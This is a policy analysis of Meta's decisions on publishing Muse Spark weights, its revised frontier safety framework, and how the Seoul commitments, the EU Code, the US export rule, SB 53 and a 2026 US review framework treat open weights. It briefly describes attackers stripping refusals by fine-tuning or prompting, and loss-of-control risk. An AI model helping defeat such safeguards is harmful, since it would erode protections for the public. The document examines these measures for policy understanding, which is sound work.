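The same day, Meta promised to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks later. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

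Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reported that Meta gave this model extra safety training before publishing it, because other people can modify open-weight models and run them independently. Meta also said that the model had passed release criteria based on its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The extra training may account for some of the nine weeks.

Muse Spark Open is the closest case to evidence that the pledge constrained a decision to publish weights. Meta withheld the weights of the first version, then published a later version with changes intended for open release. But Meta said its release test came from its own framework. The pledge would be the better explanation only if that framework came from the pledge.

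### Where Meta's release test came from

Meta published its first frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, on 3 February 2025. In the document, called the Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) wrote that it was acting in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other AI companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The main text does not mention the White House commitments.

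In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy also traced the company's framework to Seoul. The group welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but noted that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The White House commitments may have had an indirect effect by making such promises normal. But they included no promise to set risk thresholds, and there is no sign that Meta drew its thresholds from them.

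Whatever its origin, the framework explained in writing how test results would affect Meta's decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien had found no such explanation in the July 2023 announcement, where the companies promised to test their models. Meta revised this policy in April 2026 in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The table compares the two versions.

| Risk level before safeguards | February 2025 | April 2026 |
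|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable an attack that might cause a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. Meta stops development and lets only a few experts use the weights. | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. Meta continues only if safeguards bring the risk down, and tightens access to the weights. |
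| High | The model gives significant help towards such an attack. Meta does not release it and limits the weights to a core research team. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta deploys the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and tightens access and security. |
| Moderate (moderate or lower in 2026) | The model gives no significant help. Meta may release it, with security that depends on how it plans to do so. | The model could not substantially contribute. Meta may deploy it, with security that depends on how it plans to do so. |

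The first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In the second, Meta added loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. This answered one of the Center for AI Policy's criticisms, that Meta had considered only misuse by people.

### How the test works

Under the 2026 version, a new frontier model goes through five steps.

1. Meta's staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do and how they plan to offer it, including whether they intend to publish the weights.
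2. They test a version without safeguards, and two officials, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, assign a risk level.
3. Engineers add safeguards and test them against the attacks that they expect from the planned kind of release.
4. Reviewers assess the remaining risk. One of the two officials then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model.
5. Meta publishes a report on the results and the reasons for its decision.

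In 2025 Meta left the final decision to an unnamed "leadership team". It has since named the officials, which makes it clearer who is responsible. The decision is still not independent, because the chief AI officer also leads the company's AI work and the director of alignment and risk reports to him. Meta's board oversees compliance in general terms. Outside experts take part where Meta considers it appropriate, but they can't block a release.

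The third step differs most between publishing weights and offering an API. For a model on its own servers, Meta considers attackers who try to get round the safeguards with clever prompts. If it plans to publish the weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Before such a release, Meta promises to train the model on dangerous subjects itself, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss in 2025.

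Under Meta's cybersecurity test, a model can qualify for release through an API before its weights can be published. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, the model counts as moderate risk or lower. Suppose a model solves 70% of the puzzles in each category when tested as API customers would use it, but 80% in one category after extra training on hacking. Meta could offer the model through an API that doesn't allow such training, but it would have to complete harder tests before publishing the weights, because the open-weight version would provisionally count as high-risk.

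For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of a passing score for models above the moderate level. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to defeat its refusals. These thresholds are hard to apply to open-weight models, whose users can train the refusals away. Meta says it may raise the standard when the type of release makes a model riskier, but it gives no separate passing score for weights it plans to publish.

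### What changed in the 2026 version

Meta recorded in its list of changes that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. This change is probably smaller than the wording suggests, because under the 2025 version staff already had to reduce a high-risk model's danger to moderate levels, after which Meta could presumably release it. The change is more substantial for critical-risk models, which Meta had promised to stop developing until it found adequate safeguards. It may now continue developing them if it judges the risks acceptable.

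One change that Meta left out of the list made the test stricter. Under both versions, Meta considers only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools. The 2025 wording did not exclude other AI models from those tools. If a competitor had published a model that helped people make a certain weapon, Meta could have argued that its own model made nothing new possible. In 2026 Meta limited the comparison to tools other than general-purpose AI, so a dangerous release by a competitor no longer makes it easier for Meta to publish.

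Meta now keeps the older comparison only in its definition of uplift studies, which are experiments on how much a model helps people with a task. The comparison group in these studies can use the internet and existing AI models, so if a competitor's model is already very helpful, Meta's model would appear to add little. Meta could therefore still take other companies' models into account when it measures risk, even though it no longer does so when it chooses which catastrophes to consider.

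Meta also changed which models the framework covers. In the 2025 version, it defined frontier AI as models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which is close to the scope clause it had accepted in July 2023, although that version's introduction also included models that match the most advanced ones. The 2026 version also covers any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a dangerous area, and any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Meta has adopted something like the broader comparison that the White House wrote for the September 2023 signatories.

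Meta's requirements for guarding weights became vaguer. In 2025 it said who could have access to high-risk and critical models, but in 2026 it promised only "heightened access controls". In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It sets no such condition for high-risk models, so the wording is weaker for the more dangerous group. But Meta now promises to describe its weight security in the report on each release. This might have earned it the points it missed when Wang and colleagues scored the companies' disclosures.

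Meta still applies the framework to itself and can rewrite it. The 2025 version included a procedure for doing so. If a model seemed to enable an attack, but Meta then found that other obstacles would prevent a catastrophe, it would add those obstacles to the framework and could move the model from critical to high risk. This is reasonable if the obstacles are real, but nobody outside the company had to agree that they were. Even so, the framework ties release decisions to test results, which the pledge does not do.

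### Why Meta kept its best weights

Under the framework, safety could have been a reason to keep Muse Spark's weights private, but there were also commercial reasons. In the 2025 framework, Meta stated that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". Meta dropped this statement from the version dated 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as significantly more rigorous.

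Safety is a plausible reason for Meta's decision in April not to publish the weights, because its tests had found that the model was probably high-risk without safeguards. If refusals and monitoring on Meta's servers made the model acceptable, publishing the weights would have removed much of that protection. The extra safety training for Muse Spark Open also fits this explanation.

However, the model Meta published in October was based on a later version than the one it withheld. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, Muse Spark Open comes from version 1.2. If safety was the main obstacle in April, Meta must have found better safeguards or concluded from further tests that the danger was smaller than it had feared. Either is possible in six months. The best evidence would be how hard it is to undo the new safety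 training.

Commercial return explains the timing more easily. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes how the company extended access to outside developers through an API. Version 1.2 followed in August, also with closed weights at first. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, customers could pay less than a tenth of the normal price if they let Meta train future models on their inputs and outputs. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computers pays Meta nothing and sends it no data, so a free copy of Meta's best model would have competed with both its API sales and its data collection.

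Meta already had better models to sell when it published Muse Spark Open. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). In October it announced the more capable Muse Wonder models, which remain available only through its own services, including the API and a coding product. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) does not discuss whether the company will publish their weights.

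The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects Meta's sales. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reported that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model. The Llama 2 licence excluded only the largest technology companies. But the new licence allows developers to use Muse Spark Open to train other models, which the Llama 2 licence prohibited.

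Meta had also budgeted up to $72 billion for capital projects in 2025, and The Decoder suggested that its investment in AI had to start paying for itself. But Meta doesn't depend on API sales as much as some competitors. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that the company can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, and Zuckerberg criticised other developers for their high margins. The commercial value of Muse Spark may lie more in Meta's own apps. *Life After Llama* argues that Meta was investing in the abilities that matter most for its products.

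A developer that trails its rivals gains attention and outside help by publishing its weights, but it has more to give away once it catches up. The research firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark at 52 on its general index of ability when it launched, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta had much more to protect than a year earlier. Meta also reported that its new methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the computing power. Publishing Muse Spark's weights might have revealed some of those methods, which gave Meta another reason to wait.

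By August, Meta was citing competition as its argument for publishing weights. Zuckerberg released an essay alongside Muse Glimmer, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported his complaint that American restrictions were helping foreign developers. Chinese companies had by then published some of the strongest open-weight models. On one programming test, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 85, according to Arab48. Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

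There is less evidence that the US government pressed Meta to keep its weights private. The NTIA had advised against restricting the models available in 2024, and Zuckerberg was openly lobbying for fewer limits. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) lists his requests, which included looser rules on training data for open models and legal protection for distillation. He also proposed that developers share unfinished versions of their models with the government. He may have been trying to head off stricter rules, but the proposal doesn't show that officials had asked Meta to withhold Muse Spark's weights.

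Commercial interest probably explains which models Meta publishes. Since April 2026, it has published a smaller model and an older one while keeping its best for its own services. Safety testing probably explains some of the conditions, such as the extra training. The pledge doesn't help explain either the choice of models or the conditions.

Muse Wonder may help to separate the commercial motive from the safety one. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the risk to be moderate or lower with them. Meta had reached a similar conclusion about Muse Spark in April. The commercial explanation will look stronger if Meta publishes Muse Wonder only after launching a better model, and the safety explanation will look stronger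 if Meta publishes it as soon as safeguards for open weights pass its tests, while it is still Meta's best model.

### Signatories compared with other developers

If the pledge made companies more cautious, signatories should publish fewer weights than comparable companies that never signed, or test more before publishing. The signatories differ widely in what they publish. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Google publishes the smaller Gemma models and keeps its flagship Gemini models behind an API. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, including large ones.

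OpenAI's gpt-oss is the strongest case of caution among the signatories. In July 2025, two years after the pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for further safety tests, explaining that the company could not take back the weights once they were out. OpenAI then concluded that even the versions it had trained for misuse did not reach the "high" danger level in its safety framework. But OpenAI judged the model by its own framework, and the weights' permanence would have been a good reason for care even without the pledge.

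Companies that did not sign the pledge also vary in what they publish. The French developer Mistral has published the weights of some models and offered others only through its API. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after replacing the model with newer ones. Meta, which signed the pledge, did something similar with Muse Spark Open a year later. DeepSeek publishes its leading models on terms that let other companies freely sell access to them.

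A company's business model predicts whether it publishes its best models better than whether it signed the pledge does. Google, OpenAI and xAI sell access to their best models and publish weaker or older ones. Nvidia sells the chips that run other people's models, so it gains when more people use open-weight models. Meta published its best models while it earned almost nothing from selling access to them, and stopped around the time it began to build that business. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it sells API access but also publishes its leading models.

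The comparison can't rule out a small effect. Each group has only a few companies, and the White House approached mostly large American ones, so signing is correlated with nationality and size. Signatories might also have published more without the pledge. Still, the frameworks that companies now cite when they release weights do not seem to depend on having signed the pledge. For example, xAI never joined the White House commitments, but it signed the Seoul ones and published a draft risk framework in February 2025, the same month Meta published its framework.

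## How later rules treat weights that companies choose to publish

Like the White House pledge, several later measures applied their provisions on model weights only to unreleased weights. Companies accepted an international agreement with this limit in 2024, and a US export rule, a European code of practice and a Californian law included it in 2025. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly limited its reviews of new AI models to closed ones.

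This repetition is weaker evidence of a policy than it looks, because any duty to keep a file secret has to end once the file is published. The drafters' only real choice was whether to add a separate condition for publishing weights, which they did in Seoul and Brussels but not in Washington or California.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine, including Meta, were White House signatories, and the newcomers included Mistral and xAI. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", the phrase used in the White House weight pledge. This promise is one of eight practices that follow the White House's eight commitments in the same order.

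The companies also made promises that had no equivalent in 2023. Each agreed to define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough.

This condition applies to publishing weights if "deploy" includes releasing them. The text does not define the word or mention open-weight models. But it would be strange to let a company publish a dangerous model's weights while barring it from offering the model through an API, where it could still withdraw access.

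The companies also agreed to consider how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Because users can train the safeguards out of a published model, a company might stay below its threshold by offering a model through an API but exceed it by publishing the weights.

The commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so they probably covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published two months after the summit. It was less clear whether the pledge covered the model, because it only matched its best rivals. Meta did not yet need to have any thresholds, since the companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish them.

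The Seoul condition is voluntary. Each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Governments may advise on the threshold "as appropriate" but have no veto.

### The EU Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

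The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The White House had asked only for an "appropriately secure" environment.

Like the pledge, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice distinguishes between released and unreleased weights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the protection of "unreleased model parameters" among the Code's security measures, along with protection against insiders. The protection for parameters stops applying once a company publishes them.

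But a signatory also has to deal with the risk of the release itself. According to ALLAI, it must bring any systemic risk to an acceptable level "before any progression". For example, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data or give people access in stages. A developer that could not make open release acceptably safe would have to keep the model behind an API or not release it.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, about a week after the Commission published it. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Nick Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. He did not single out the provisions on weights.

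Open release does not seem to explain Meta's refusal to sign, since Mistral also publishes weights and did sign. Meta had accepted a similar condition in Seoul a year earlier, though there it could set its own thresholds and no regulator enforced them. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the AI Act, so it still has to show by other means that its most capable models meet the Act's requirements.

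### The US export rule

The US government came closest to regulating weights directly in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export controls called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The bureau would normally have refused, but 18 allied countries and companies based there could often have received weights without a licence if they met security requirements.

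The rule did not cover published weights. According to its first note, it "does not control the 'parameters' of any artificial intelligence model that have been 'published'".

The exemption could have had the odd effect of making it easier to publish weights than to give them to one foreign company. An American developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company, and the agency would normally have refused it. If the developer had put the weights on a public website instead, the Brazilian company and everyone else could have downloaded them without a licence.

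The agency also exempted most models built from published weights. Somebody who retrained a published model and kept the result private would have needed an export licence only if the extra training passed a threshold. That threshold was at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the amount that brought a new model under the rule.

Under a second note, publishing a model could also exempt other companies' closed models from the licence requirement. A closed model needed a licence only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than the amount needed to match the best published model. For example, if matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ was exempt. The second threshold could rise whenever somebody published a stronger model, but the agency did not intend to lower it when training became more efficient.

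The agency reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. This makes sense, but it gave companies that publish weights considerable influence over the rule. By publishing a very strong model, Meta could have freed weaker closed models from export control without asking the government.

Officials warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities". A published copy could give the same access, so the exemption for published weights needed a justification. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons for it.

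- No open-weight model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations.
- The best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones.
- The benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". Small groups could use them to study safety or build specialised products, such as translation tools, and governments could test them.

The first two reasons were true in January 2025, but later releases could change that. The agency promised to keep monitoring the risks, citing the NTIA's report, but it did not specify what finding would end the exemption.

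The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries. The rule did not restrict open weights, so they were not the reason for the withdrawal.

### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Meta's revenue is well above that, so those duties apply to it once it begins to train a large enough model.

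California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 explicitly covers tampering, which the pledge covered only indirectly.

The law sets no minimum standard of security, but a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make misleading claims about doing so. Violations can lead to civil penalties. The developer can remove details that would help a thief as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. This improves on the pledge, under which most signatories disclosed nothing specific about how they protected their weights.

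SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly, without injuring anyone, the developer would apparently not have to tell the state under this provision.

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to describe how it secures them, but other duties still apply. The law counts publication as deployment, since it defines "deploy" as making a model available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A large developer must therefore issue a report before or when it publishes the weights, and the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the model later causes a catastrophe, the developer must report this to the state within 15 days of discovering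 it.

Sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company that gave weights to a few academics for testing, somewhat as Meta did with the original LLaMA, would probably still have to cover the weights' security in its framework. The White House had not made clear whether such weights were "unreleased".

California does not prohibit developers from publishing a dangerous model. In principle, a company could find a catastrophic risk, summarise it in the report and release the weights the same day. The main obstacle would be the company's own framework. If Meta promised in its framework not to release models above a certain level of risk, releasing one would break the law. Meta could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

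California's law is stricter about the comparisons that developers may use to dismiss a risk. They can disregard dangerous information from a model if the public can already get much the same information from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse a release by pointing to a competitor's open-weight model. Meta made a similar change to its framework in April 2026, after the law passed, but did not cite the law as the reason.

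### The US review framework of 2026

In early June 2026, Donald Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. The White House presented it to companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Most of what is known about it therefore comes from leaks.

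The order is public, but officials will use a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it qualifies for review. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the order as stating that this process is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. The government thus ruled out a veto over any release, whether through an API or as open weights.

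The order also requires safeguards for models under review, including cybersecurity and protection against insiders. These resemble the safeguards in the 2023 pledge, except that the government must now help keep the models secure.

The claim that the framework excludes open-weight models comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Other sources indicated that the framework did not include open-weight models, and even companies that work with such models did not know whether they could submit them voluntarily.

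The White House has not explained the exclusion, but Tech Brew suggested two reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a government review of them would achieve little. The administration may also want American companies to publish more models and compete with China's.

The first reason is weak because reviewers could test a model without its safeguards, as Meta does before releasing weights, and learn roughly what the public will be able to do with it. Easily removed safeguards are a reason to test an open-weight model more thoroughly.

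The second reason has more support. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told an interviewer that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". But Nolan reported concerns that the exclusion could work against this policy, because customers might prefer closed models if they come to see them as approved by the government. She also noted that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over their developers anyway.

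The administration may still add open-weight models to the framework. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cited people familiar with the 4 August meeting who said that officials were considering doing so. These sources are also unnamed, but their account is consistent with the Axios report that the participants discussed open-source models.

Meta and Nvidia, both major publishers of open-weight models, attended the meeting. Nolan wrote that the companies there agreed to the proposed arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that the White House had announced no agreement and that no participant had publicly described one. It also cited a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft. Meta was not named among them, and there is no public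 evidence that it asked for the exclusion.

Meta could still benefit from the framework's reported terms. Officials could have asked to review Muse Spark 1.2 in August, when it was closed, if they considered it state-of-the-art and a security risk. The open version that Meta published in October would have been outside the framework under those terms, although it gave the public more control over the model.

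The government's toughest known action against a released model also concerned closed weights. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic strengthened their security, according to Forlini. Officials could do this because Anthropic, unlike a company that has published its weights, still controlled access to both models.

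### Protecting openness or avoiding the question

The table compares the pledge with the later texts. "Condition" here means a requirement that could stop a company from publishing weights.

| Text | Status | Protection of unreleased weights | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, July 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | None; the companies agreed that someone should consider security risks |
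| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | Yes | Risk must stay below the company's own threshold |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Binding, but withdrawn in May 2025 | Yes, for exports | None; published weights were exempt |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes | Systemic risk must be acceptable first |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Binding | Yes, by methods the company chooses | None in the law itself, but the company must issue a report and follow its own framework |
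| US review framework, August 2026 | Voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly, during the review | None; open-weight models are reportedly excluded |

One explanation for the American texts is that officials valued openness and decided to protect it. The export rule supports this, because the agency described the benefits of open weights and concluded that they outweighed the risks. Six months later, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) was more emphatic. It states that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It cites benefits to businesses and researchers, and also argues that American open models could become global standards.

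These are reasons to want open models in general. They don't settle whether a company should publish a particular model that substantially helps someone build a weapon, and the Action Plan's passage on open models does not discuss such a case. A government can encourage open release and set a limit for the most dangerous models without contradicting itself.

The other explanation is that officials and lawmakers kept putting off a decision about that limit. In California, the best evidence for this is SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In an analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it took "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Lawmakers required developers to disclose the risks of a release but did not say which risks were too great. The veto concerned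 the whole bill, however, so it does not show that open weights were the main objection.

Federal policy on open weights also shows signs of delay. The export agency exempted open weights "for now" and promised to watch them, as the NTIA had advised. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were only months behind closed ones, which weakened one of the agency's reasons for the exemption. Yet the next federal scheme reportedly left open models out again without a public explanation, while officials were already discussing adding them.

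On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators called for a public framework. According to Campus Technology, they wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a security risk. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. One of the five, Mark Warner, had raised open-source models with the companies three years earlier.

Legal habit may partly explain the pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its exemption for open weights as consistent with its general practice, and its rule relied on an existing definition of "published" material. To control open weights, officials would have had to depart from that practice.

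Protecting openness is the better explanation for the January 2025 rule, since the agency weighed the benefits against the risks and gave its reasons. It explains the 2026 framework less well. The administration clearly wants more American open-weight models, but it has not publicly explained why a model that warrants a security review when closed should be exempt when anyone can download it.
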